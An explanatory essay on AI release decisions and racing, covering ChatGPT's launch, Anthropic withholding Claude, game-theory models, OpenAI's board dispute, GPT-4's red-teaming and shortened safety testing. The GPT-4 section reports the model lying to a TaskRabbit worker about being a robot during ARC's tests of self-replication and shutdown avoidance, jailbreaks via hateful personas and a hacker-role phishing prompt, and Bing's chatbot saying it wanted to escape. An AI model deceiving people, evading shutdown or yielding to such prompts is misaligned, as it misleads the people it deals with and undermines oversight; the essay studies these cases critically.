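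Fundraising is another possible explanation for the timing. OpenAI was raising money when it launched ChatGPT, though the company said this was a coincidence. Documents that Kahn saw projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022, against costs of about $545 million, of which $416 million was for computing and data. OpenAI needed investors, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced an investment that Kahn put at up to $10 billion. But ChatGPT's makers expected the free chatbot to attract only 50,000 people, which makes fundraising a less convincing reason for the launch.

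The low guesses are also a problem for the rivalry explanation, because managers have little reason to race for a market that they think barely exists. Altman may have expected more than his staff did, although he said in January 2023 that he would have predicted about a tenth of the excitement. The managers may also have seen the launch as a precaution that would make OpenAI first if chatbots turned out to matter. It would take two weeks' work on a system that was mostly finished, and the "research preview" label would soften any embarrassment.

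This reasoning did not consider how the launch might affect other companies. If 50,000 people had tried ChatGPT, rivals would have had little reason to change their plans, so employees who expected a small audience would also have seen little risk of accelerating AI development. Within weeks of the launch, Google had declared an internal "code red".

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 but did not release it. The company later said it had held Claude back to do safety research. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, and two colleagues gave a second reason in a 2023 paper, that Anthropic wanted to avoid adding to the hype about AI. That reason could justify a longer wait, because a company that feared starting a race would hold its model back until somebody else had started one, even if its safety research was finished.

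Anthropic launched Claude a few months after ChatGPT, when withholding it could no longer keep a capable chatbot from the public. A company worried about starting a race would wait like this. Some people who had spoken with Amodei came away believing that Anthropic had a general policy of building the strongest models it could for research but letting others release that level of capability first. They based this on conversations and an offhand line in a blog post, and others pointed out that Anthropic had never published such a promise.

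A less flattering explanation, that Anthropic held back for commercial reasons, also fits the dates. Before ChatGPT, nobody had shown that the public wanted a chatbot, and OpenAI's testers had been lukewarm, so a young company with limited money had good reason to let another company find out first. Anthropic explained its motives only later, when holding back had become part of its reputation.

Reuters reported that Anthropic then spent about three years catching up. In its first two years ChatGPT reached 300 million weekly users and $4 billion in revenue, according to The Verge, and its name came to stand for the whole technology. Anthropic lost years of consumer business by releasing second, but the late start was probably not the only cause of the gap. In late 2024, for example, Amodei had to move researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering,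 because OpenAI had developed them first. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, put it ahead with business customers in late 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 its revenue run rate was above the figure reported for OpenAI.

If Anthropic's account is true, the rumour that reached OpenAI was correct that Anthropic had a chatbot, but OpenAI's managers hurried to beat a launch that Anthropic was not planning. They may not have known that Claude was on hold, and Anthropic could not easily have convinced them, because a company about to launch could also claim to be waiting.

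### The choice as a game

Game theory can describe how two companies decide whether to launch or hold. Suppose each has a finished chatbot and must choose without knowing what the other will do. If both hold, each gets 3, because they have time to improve and test their products. If both release, each gets 1. If only one releases, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what OpenAI or Anthropic stood to gain. In the last row of the table, only the reward for releasing alone changes, from 4 to 2.

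| A company's choice | Its payoff if the rival holds | Its payoff if the rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 | 0 |
| Release, when being first is worth 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Release, when being first is worth 2 | 2 | 1 |

When being first is worth 4, each company does better by releasing, whether its rival holds (4 instead of 3) or releases (1 instead of 0). Both release and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better information does not help, because a company that knows its rival will hold still gains by releasing.

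When being first is worth only 2, the right choice depends on the probability p that the rival holds. Holding is worth 3p on average, and releasing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p, or when p is above 50 per cent.

Suppose managers think there is a 70 per cent chance that the rival will hold. Holding is worth 2.1 and releasing 1.7, so they hold. Then a rumour lowers their estimate to 40 per cent. Holding is now worth 1.2 and releasing 1.4, so they release. The rival may never have intended to launch, but if its managers learn that the rumour has spread, they may expect the first company to launch and hurry out their own model.

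Managers should hold only if they are sure enough that the rival will hold too, and that threshold depends on how much a company gains by going first and loses by going second. If going first is worth 2.5 instead of 2, the threshold rises from 50 to 67 per cent, and at 3 or above managers can gain nothing by holding, however sure they are. If the company that held gets 0.5 instead of 0, because it can catch up later as Anthropic did, the threshold falls from 50 to 33 per cent. Managers who exaggerate the penalty for coming second will therefore launch on weaker rumours of a rival's launch.

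Holding a model back is harder when there are more rivals. Suppose that a launch by any one rival is enough to beat the company, and that each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of waiting. With one rival, managers can be fairly confident that it will wait. With seven, each will probably wait, but the chance that all of them do is about 48 per cent, which is below the threshold.

### Racing to the Precipice

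*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e, or "enmity", is how much the team minds losing.

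Suppose first that no team knows any of the n teams' capabilities, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so this raises the team's expected payoff by εse/μ. But the team already had a one in n chance of winning, and if it wins it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects are equal when s = μ/(en), and no team can then do better by changing only its own safety. If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

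If instead every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team wins, and its level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e. The smaller its lead, the more risk it has to take to stay ahead.

The next table gives the probability of disaster under these formulas when μ is 1, which means that skimping on safety can make up for any shortage of capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Everybody's capability is known |
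|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

An extra team makes a disaster more likely in both cases, and lower enmity makes it less likely. Surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know more about one another. Armstrong and his colleagues classed this as an information hazard, a harm from spreading true information.

The rumour about Anthropic fits part of this model. It gave OpenAI's managers reason to think their lead was smaller than they might have thought, and in the model a smaller lead means less safety. But every team in the model is always trying to win, so the model doesn't cover a company that finishes a chatbot and keeps it private. In the two-company game with the lower reward for going first, information about a rival's intentions can prevent a launch. If OpenAI's managers had known that Anthropic was holding Claude back, their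 estimate of p would have risen.

In the model, winning is also final and disaster is total, but ChatGPT was a weak system that OpenAI could switch off, and its launch did not end the race. The staff feared ridicule in November 2022, so the model describes the pressure on them better than it describes the danger.

Later studies reach different conclusions about whether secrecy helps. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. The conclusions probably differ because teams in a single race cut safety when they see a rival close behind, while firms trying to restrain each other over many rounds need to see that the other is also holding back.

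Gan's own model is about how fast companies do research, not when they release products. In the model, three competing companies pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, while a rule binding all of them would stretch it to 69 months. If only one company slows to the pace that rule would set, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan takes the 18 months from an illustrative scenario, so the exact figures mean little for 2022. The general pattern still suggests that Anthropic could not have prevented a race by holding Claude back, even if everyone had known about it.

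People also behave this way in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competing against an opponent chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The game was simplified, with no product or public to worry about, but the participants' choices support the idea that fear of losing can change how people treat a risk without changing how large they think it is.

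### The dispute over Helen Toner's paper

Toner's paper led to a dispute on OpenAI's board over the two companies' choices. She wrote it with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels at CSET, the policy research centre at Georgetown University where she worked, and they published it in October 2023. It was mainly about how governments can judge one another's intentions on AI, and it examined "costly signals", statements or actions that harm the sender if it fails to follow through. A public promise to test models is one example, because a company that breaks it loses some of its reputation. One of the paper's three case studies was about how companies release language models.

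"Decoding Intentions" classed Anthropic's delay as an instalment cost, meaning one that the sender of a signal bears later. It argued that Anthropic, by waiting until another company released a similar product, had shown that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's launch appeared to have set off. Anthropic did lose something by waiting, if Reuters is right about the three years. The delay was evidence of Anthropic's intentions for readers in 2023, but Anthropic explained it too late to calm its main rival, OpenAI, whose managers had heard in November 2022 that the chatbot existed.

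Altman objected to the paper. According to the host of the TED AI Show, who interviewed Toner in May 2024, the paper seemed critical of OpenAI and kinder to a competitor, and it appeared while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the data OpenAI had used to build its models. A chief executive has reason to worry when one of his directors publishes criticism that a regulator could quote. But Toner was writing as a researcher, for policymakers, and OpenAI's non-profit board existed to put the public good ahead of the company's commercial interests.

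Toner said in the interview that the press had made too much of the paper. She complained that Altman had lied to other board members to push her off the board. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, which reproduced the conversation, noted that earlier reports in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal matched her account. The quarrel came in late October 2023, when the directors were already discussing whether to fire Altman. They fired him on 17 November, he returned within days, and Toner left the board.

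She also said that the board received no notice of the launch and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all sat on the board in 2022, so she must have meant its other members. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, sent the TED programme a statement that did not address the claim. He said that a law firm's review had found that the directors had not fired Altman over product safety or the pace of development. This does not contradict Toner, who blamed a loss of trust. OpenAI did not publish the review, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

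Lightcap told CNBC that Altman liked to move quickly from topic to topic, so spending a whole meeting on ChatGPT meant that it was important. That makes it harder to believe that Altman thought a research preview for a few tens of thousands of people was too minor to report to the board. If Toner is right, the executives had argued at length about whether to launch, but the outside directors never had the chance to ask whether a rumour about Anthropic was a good enough reason.

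## Waiting in order to test: GPT-4's delay and the shorter tests that followed

When OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in November 2022, it was already holding back a stronger model, GPT-4, which had finished training in August. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, staff and outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour in the model and trained it to behave better. Two years later, some of OpenAI's testers had less than a week to test a new model.

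### What a delay buys

A delay makes a model safer only if the company uses the time for three jobs. Testers look for things the model should not do. Staff then train the model not to do them, or build filters around it. Finally, testers check the model again, because a fix may only partly work or may cause a new fault, such as refusing harmless requests. A company short of time may skip this last job and release a version that nobody has tested.

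Suppose testers have a one in ten chance each week of finding a particular dangerous behaviour. Their chance of having found it after n weeks is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10 per cent after one week, 57 per cent after eight and 94 per cent after 26. Another 26 weeks would add only about six points, which supports the argument some staff make against a very long delay. But some faults are much harder to find than others. If 10 per cent is only the average, testers will find the easy faults early, and more of the hard ones will remain undetected than the formula predicts.

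Better tools raise the weekly chance. To find in one week what these testers find in eight, they would have to raise it from 10 to 57 per cent. OpenAI defended its short tests in 2025 partly by claiming that better tools let it test faster.

### What the testers found in GPT-4

OpenAI reported the tests in its *GPT-4 System Card*. A system card is a developer's account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually worked with more than 50, in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity and disinformation. They worked as a "red team", attacking the model on purpose to find its flaws, and started with an early version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but had given few safeguards. By contrast, most of the researchers who tried to get dangerous information out of ChatGPT after its launch had only the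 public version with its safeguards on, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023).

The weapons experts researched the same questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened their research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. It could not design new biochemical substances, and its longer answers were more often vague or wrong. OpenAI concluded that the model alone would not enable anyone to build a weapon, but would help people without scientific training more than it helped experts. In cybersecurity, GPT-4 could explain weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at exploiting them. Given background on a company, it wrote convincing phishing emails to its employees.

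One tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a database of molecules and a tool for checking what suppliers sold. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the tester used the model to find a similar compound that anyone could apparently buy. In the first published version of the card, OpenAI wrote that the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address, which it took as a sign that some barriers existed. In a later version, it added that the compound had then arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI did not know whether the supplier had made a mistake.

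The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and avoid being shut down. The versions ARC tested could not. In one task, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help with a test that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment.

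ARC never had the version that OpenAI launched, which could process more text at once and solved problems better. ARC also couldn't give the model extra training for the tasks, as a determined attacker might. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to do both to judge the launched model reliably, but it launched the model before ARC had done either. OpenAI's staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release, and had tested similar versions earlier.

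### What changed before the launch

To teach GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, OpenAI had people rank its answers and a second copy of GPT-4 grade them. The second copy used a written rubric from staff to classify each answer as, for example, a proper refusal, an evasive one or harmful content. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing dangerous requests and also for answering harmless ones, since the early version had refused too many of those. Some of the training data came from ChatGPT's users, including answers they had flagged as false. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in a rush, thus helped staff improve GPT-4 while they delayed its release.

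When a tester asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version offered ideas and the launch version declined. The card contains a dozen or so pairs like this, which OpenAI admits it hand-picked. These are its measurements:

| Measure | Comparison | GPT-4 at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests for forbidden content | GPT-3.5 | 82 per cent less often |
| Following OpenAI's policy on sensitive requests, such as medical advice | GPT-3.5 | 29 per cent more often |
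| Toxic text on a standard set of prompts | GPT-3.5: 6.48 per cent | 0.73 per cent |
| Accuracy on questions that tempt people into common errors | An earlier version: about 30 per cent | About 60 per cent |

In three of the four rows, OpenAI compared GPT-4 with an older and weaker model, so the improvement reflects both months of safety work and every other difference between the two models. To measure what the delay achieved, OpenAI would have needed to run the early and final versions of GPT-4 on the same forbidden requests and publish both scores. The hand-picked pairs suggest that the final version would have done much better, but they don't show by how much.

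OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards were "limited and remain brittle in some cases". Developers who built on GPT-4 could give it standing instructions, and using these to assign it a character with hateful views was one of the most effective ways to get around its training.

### Eight months or six

The first version of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published on 15 March, included the system card and gave eight months as the time spent on safety research, risk assessment and improvement before launch. A later version of the card gives six months, with a footnote explaining that some safety work, such as testing earlier snapshots of the model, had begun before then. OpenAI also gave six months in its public description of GPT-4.

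Both texts date the start of the work to early August 2022, a little over seven months before the launch. OpenAI did not explain the change from eight months to six. Counting every calendar month from August to March gives eight, while the figure of six probably leaves out the early work mentioned in the footnote. The change therefore does not mean that OpenAI waited two months less than it first claimed.

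*GPT-4′s release was delayed by ~8 months*, an online forum post, suggests that OpenAI may not have held the model back at all, and may simply have needed these months to turn a newly trained model into a usable product while running safety tests. OpenAI's account partly supports this, because the training that made GPT-4 refuse harmful requests also made it better at following ordinary ones. But OpenAI also said it took so long partly because it feared speeding up rivals. Members of the public were already using Microsoft's GPT-4-based chatbot in February, so an earlier launch was possible. OpenAI therefore chose at least part of the wait, but the published record does not show how many weeks.

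OpenAI's six-month delay was unrelated to the six-month pause proposed in an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published on 22 March 2023, after GPT-4 was already out. The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, whereas OpenAI had acted alone in delaying the release of a model it had already trained.

### An outside tester's account

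Nathan Labenz's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* gave a much less flattering account of the testing. OpenAI gave him access to GPT-4 by email in August 2022 because his company, Waymark, was a customer. He was so struck by the model that he asked to join the red team, and by his own account he tested it 80 hours a week for the next two months.

He recalled about 30 testers, only half of them active and most with little skill at writing prompts. OpenAI gave them little guidance or feedback. He thought many underestimated GPT-4 because they worded their questions in ways that stopped it from reasoning step by step. In any test of dangerous abilities, poorly worded questions may lead a tester to report that a model cannot do something when it can.

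The first version Labenz used would help with anything. When he played an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. Late in the project, OpenAI gave the testers a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but Labenz found that it still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible. The launch version refused a very similar question. If OpenAI had released the model in the autumn, when it believed it had fixed this fault, the public would have received a version that still had it. The later months were useful in this case because testers had tested the model again.

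The delay was less useful against phishing, because OpenAI had chosen not to fix the problem. Labenz had a prompt that told the model it was a hacker trying to trick someone, and he reported that it worked on every version of GPT-4 until a new one in November 2023. He said a subtler prompt still worked on that version. He believed OpenAI could have fixed the problem cheaply.

Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch because he expected GPT-4 to do far more good than harm. He also said that the company did not have the model under control and that the next one might be too dangerous to release. He asked what conditions a model had to meet before release, and staff said they could not tell him. He then approached a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Another tester told OpenAI about the conversation, and the company removed Labenz from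 the red team. According to Labenz, staff also told the board member not to trust him.

He published this a year later, days after the board had fired Altman, when a story about an uninformed board was bound to attract attention. He had worked almost entirely alone, so he could not easily judge how hard the other testers were trying. His figure of 30 testers is compatible with OpenAI's figure of more than 50, since others may have joined after he left in the autumn. But he also praised OpenAI for trying out its safety training on ChatGPT, a weaker model, before releasing GPT-4, and said the company had since earned much of his trust.

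### Microsoft did not wait

OpenAI had shared GPT-4 with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. In February 2023, about five weeks before OpenAI launched the model, Microsoft gave a limited group of users a chatbot based on an unreleased version in its search engine, Bing. OpenAI's staff had warned Microsoft to go slowly, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by TechYes. Within days, users found that the chatbot could insult them, lie and sulk. It told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine. Microsoft limited the length of conversations and took months to allow long ones again.

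Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have met similar behaviour months before Roose did. Microsoft told Semafor at the time that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". The New Yorker later reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 itself there. According to a summary in Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft had gone ahead without approval from the two companies' board for reviewing new systems. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned of the test informally after an OpenAI board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the New Yorker published its article.

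Microsoft has written that the joint Deployment Safety Board grew out of processes set up in 2021 and reviews powerful models before their first release or later deployment. It also says the board reviewed GPT-4. This is compatible with the New Yorker's report if the board reviewed the main launch but not the trial in India. A review that one partner can skip does not protect the people in the trial. People using Bing in India were already talking to GPT-4 without knowing it while OpenAI was telling its own testers nothing about launch dates.

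### From months to a week

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the tests for catastrophic risks in its Preparedness Framework. Three people told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush these tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before testing began.

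A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the evaluations had taken one week and that the schedule had been "squeezed", but said a week had been enough. The team had practised beforehand and arranged for human evaluators to be ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He had also agreed with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

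Under that plan the tests could change which model OpenAI launched, but not when. Staff may find it easier to report a bad result if the company has something else to launch, but the plan left the team little time to investigate an ambiguous one. OpenAI also had to warn the advisers who reviewed the team's findings that their time would be limited. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. But the preparedness team member said that OpenAI was rethinking its approach and that the team had agreed not to do it that way again.

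The staff who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, so they were objecting to how OpenAI treated the procedure. If a company hurries through a procedure when it expects no problems, staff will find it hard to slow the procedure down when they do expect problems. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on long-term risks, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates.

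Outside experts tested GPT-4o for much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published on 8 August, almost three months after the launch, reports that red teamers worked with successive versions from early March to late June, first through an internal tool and finally through the full iPhone app. Some of this work came after the launch. That made sense for features OpenAI was still withholding, but it was too late to stop the release of the rest.

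### From six months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers just days to evaluate its newest models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people from OpenAI and outside groups. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model. One source said that people had six months to test GPT-4 and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). A one-week test would probably have missed those abilities. A person testing o3 said OpenAI had been more thorough when the technology was less important, and called the new approach "reckless".

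The sources attributed the hurry to competition. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* lists Meta, Google and xAI as rivals, and TechBriefly adds DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open-weight models. OpenAI had rushed ChatGPT because of a rumour about one competitor, but by 2025 it had several competitors that were constantly releasing models.

OpenAI's critics also objected to its testing methods. The company had promised to give models extra training on dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, to see how much help a determined attacker could get from the models. This requires special data and outside experts. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model, included such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former technical employee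 also criticised testing "checkpoints", intermediate versions that staff continue to improve after the tests.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The checkpoints may have been almost identical to the final model for o3, but GPT-4's final version was better than the ones ARC tested in ways relevant to the tests. Automation does make it more efficient to test for faults that testers already know about, because a program can repeat thousands of known tests overnight. But it is less likely to discover an ability that nobody has thought to look for, as the testers did with GPT-4.

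The periods in these accounts measure different things:

| Model | Launch | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | Most of OpenAI's safety work before launch, but not its tests of earlier snapshots |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week | OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risk |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Early March to late June 2024 | Red teaming by outside experts, partly after launch |
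| o3 | April 2025 | Under a week | The time some testers had for their evaluations |

Comparing GPT-4's six months with o3's few days exaggerates the change, because the six months included training and repairs, and OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on GPT-4's final version only four days before launch. But GPT-4's early testers had months to find its faults, and according to the Financial Times' sources, o3's testers did not. Outside testers gain work and influence from longer tests, but the complaints came from inside OpenAI too. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who pointed out that no law required the companies to tell the public what their models could do and added that "they're all in a rush."

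### Clauses that make waiting depend on rivals

Soon after that report, OpenAI published the revised Preparedness Framework, under which it may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the same revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

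In its 2018 charter, which it quoted in GPT-4's system card, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. The 2025 clause, by contrast, lets OpenAI be less strict if a rival is careless.

Anthropic also made waiting depend on rivals when it dropped its original promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the Responsible Scaling Policy adopted in February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

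Kaplan argues that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the public faces the same dangerous models and the company doing the most safety work loses its lead. OpenAI's clause has a simpler justification. Once anyone can use a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI protects few people by imposing strict safeguards on customers who use a similar model. Publishing the conditions in advance is also more honest than making a promise that managers expect to break.

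This reasoning depends on the second release adding little risk. But a company with hundreds of millions of users can bring a dangerous ability to many more people than an obscure rival, even if their models are equally capable. OpenAI also has to judge the rival's safeguards when a lower estimate would let it sell more. Kokotajlo's complaint about disclosure applies here, because outsiders can't check that judgment if the company tells the public little about its models. OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival prevents it from abandoning them altogether, but the minimum still depends on whichever company is least careful.

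Anthropic's condition has a different weakness. If two companies both promise to pause only when they have a significant lead, the promise binds at most one of them at a time, and neither when they are level. In the race that Armstrong and his colleagues modelled, companies take the greatest risks when the gap between them is small, which is when Anthropic's condition would let it carry on. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and both companies did hold models back in 2026. But a rival deciding whether to wait cannot count on Anthropic to wait too, as it could have if Anthropic had kept its original promise.

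## Whether a public launch speeds up rivals

The clauses that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted in 2025 and 2026 let each company lower its own requirements when its rivals push ahead. Staff who want to withhold a model argue that a company's own launch also makes its rivals hurry. In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI called this danger "acceleration risk," meaning that racing companies lower their safety standards, bad practices spread, and powerful AI arrives sooner. These effects can occur separately. For example, a rival alarmed by a launch may skip tests on a chatbot it has already built without training its next model any earlier.

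### How a launch reaches rivals

A launch can affect rivals through six main channels, and a company that withholds a model closes only some of them.

| Channel | How it speeds up a rival | What opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of customers | Managers learn that people will use and pay for such a product | A popular public launch |
| Investors' money | The rival can buy more chips and train larger models | Mostly a popular public launch |
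| Staff moving | New recruits bring know-how that nobody has published | Nothing in particular, since people change jobs anyway |
| Learning from outputs | The rival trains its own model on the stronger model's answers | Any access for outsiders |
| Knowledge that a result is possible | Managers spend money on an approach that they know can work | An announcement, or even a rumour |
| Pressure to cut testing | The rival launches sooner because it fears coming second | A launch, or the expectation of one |

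Withholding a model is most effective at stopping rivals from learning from its outputs. A company can send a stronger model many questions, collect the answers and train its own model on them, a practice loosely called distillation. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives an example using DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a hard mathematics contest. Of two smaller models trained on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent.

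When a company trains its model on R1's answers, about 4 billion tokens are enough. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers, and Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many. Epoch roughly guesses that a company can cut the computing power it needs several-fold this way, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came third on one widely used index of model ability, and the newsletter Interconnects concluded that training on American models' answers had contributed little to it, if anything.

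Staff who move to rivals take their knowledge with them, whether or not their old employer releases its models. People who built GPT-3 took what they knew to Anthropic. GPT-4's system card lists the exchange of unwritten know-how between scientists as one of the structural causes of acceleration, and no company can stop that exchange by postponing a launch. A successful launch may lead more staff to move by making the people who worked on it more attractive to rivals. But researchers also move from smaller companies to the leading ones, so the companies that are behind do not always gain overall.

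Rivals can also learn that something is possible without using the model. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed in 1954 that it was possible. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting protein shapes, a small group of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had published few details.

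### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI tried to estimate acceleration risk before it launched GPT-4. It recruited expert forecasters, chosen for their scores in forecasting competitions, and asked them how changing features of the launch, such as its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, might affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting a further six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

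OpenAI published no figures, so readers cannot tell whether the forecasters thought a six-month delay would hold rivals back by five months or by a week. It also did not disclose how many forecasters took part, what the indicators were, how much the forecasters disagreed or what they predicted about different ways of selling access. OpenAI described the method as still experimental.

The finding about delay may also be partly an artifact of the indicator. Suppose the indicator was the number of rival chatbots on sale by the end of 2023, and that rivals need six months to answer GPT-4. If OpenAI launches in March, their chatbots appear in September and are counted. If OpenAI launches in September, they appear the following March, too late to be counted. The delay lowers the indicator even though the rivals worked just as fast. Governments and safety researchers could still use the extra six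 months, but the rivals would not have slowed down relative to OpenAI.

Nobody can check these forecasts afterwards either. Forecasters build their track records on questions that events eventually settle, such as who wins an election. But OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, so nobody can observe how rivals would have behaved if it had launched in September.

OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. It described the launch as a balance between reducing risk, allowing good uses and learning from deployment, but did not explain why the forecasts did not justify a longer wait. By March 2023 the case for waiting had weakened in one respect, since Google had announced its own chatbot and Anthropic was about to launch one.

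OpenAI wrote that it had learned from recent launches that a quiet announcement helps little when a product gives people easy access to a new ability. It did not name the launches, but ChatGPT, its "low-key research preview", fits the description. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. This made GPT-4 harder to copy, but it did not hide that GPT-4 existed or that people would pay for it.

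### What happened after ChatGPT

Google presented LaMDA, a model for conversation, in May 2021, well before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but let the public try it only in small demonstrations. After its managers declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. ChatGPT's launch led Google to release a product based on a model it had already built.

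Google also changed how it reviewed new products. In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept, and had set up a fast-track review called the Green Lane. That April, Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested Bard before its launch had called it "a pathological liar". Bloomberg also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on responsible innovation, had overruled members of her team who judged Bard not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited experimental launch.

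The Bard records are the best evidence that one company's launch lowered another's standards, because they include plans and internal messages from the time. A kinder reading is possible, since Google's reviews may have been slower than necessary and Bard, which began with a waiting list, did no known serious harm. But the managers were responding to a competitor and had no new evidence that Bard was safe.

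Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-4. Two days later the Chinese search company Baidu presented Ernie Bot, and Alibaba followed in April. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so people there had to look to local companies for a chatbot. OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4's effect on international stability and predicted that it would most likely come through greater demand for competitors' products in other countries. The Chinese launches fit that prediction, though Baidu had been training large language models since before ChatGPT.

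All of this happened within five months, which is too short for a company to plan, train and test a frontier model from scratch. ChatGPT therefore mostly brought forward the release of models that companies had already built or were building. The argument that rivals would have arrived anyway is well supported for building models but weaker for releasing them, because Google was worried about its reputation and Anthropic was, by one account, waiting for somebody else to go first.

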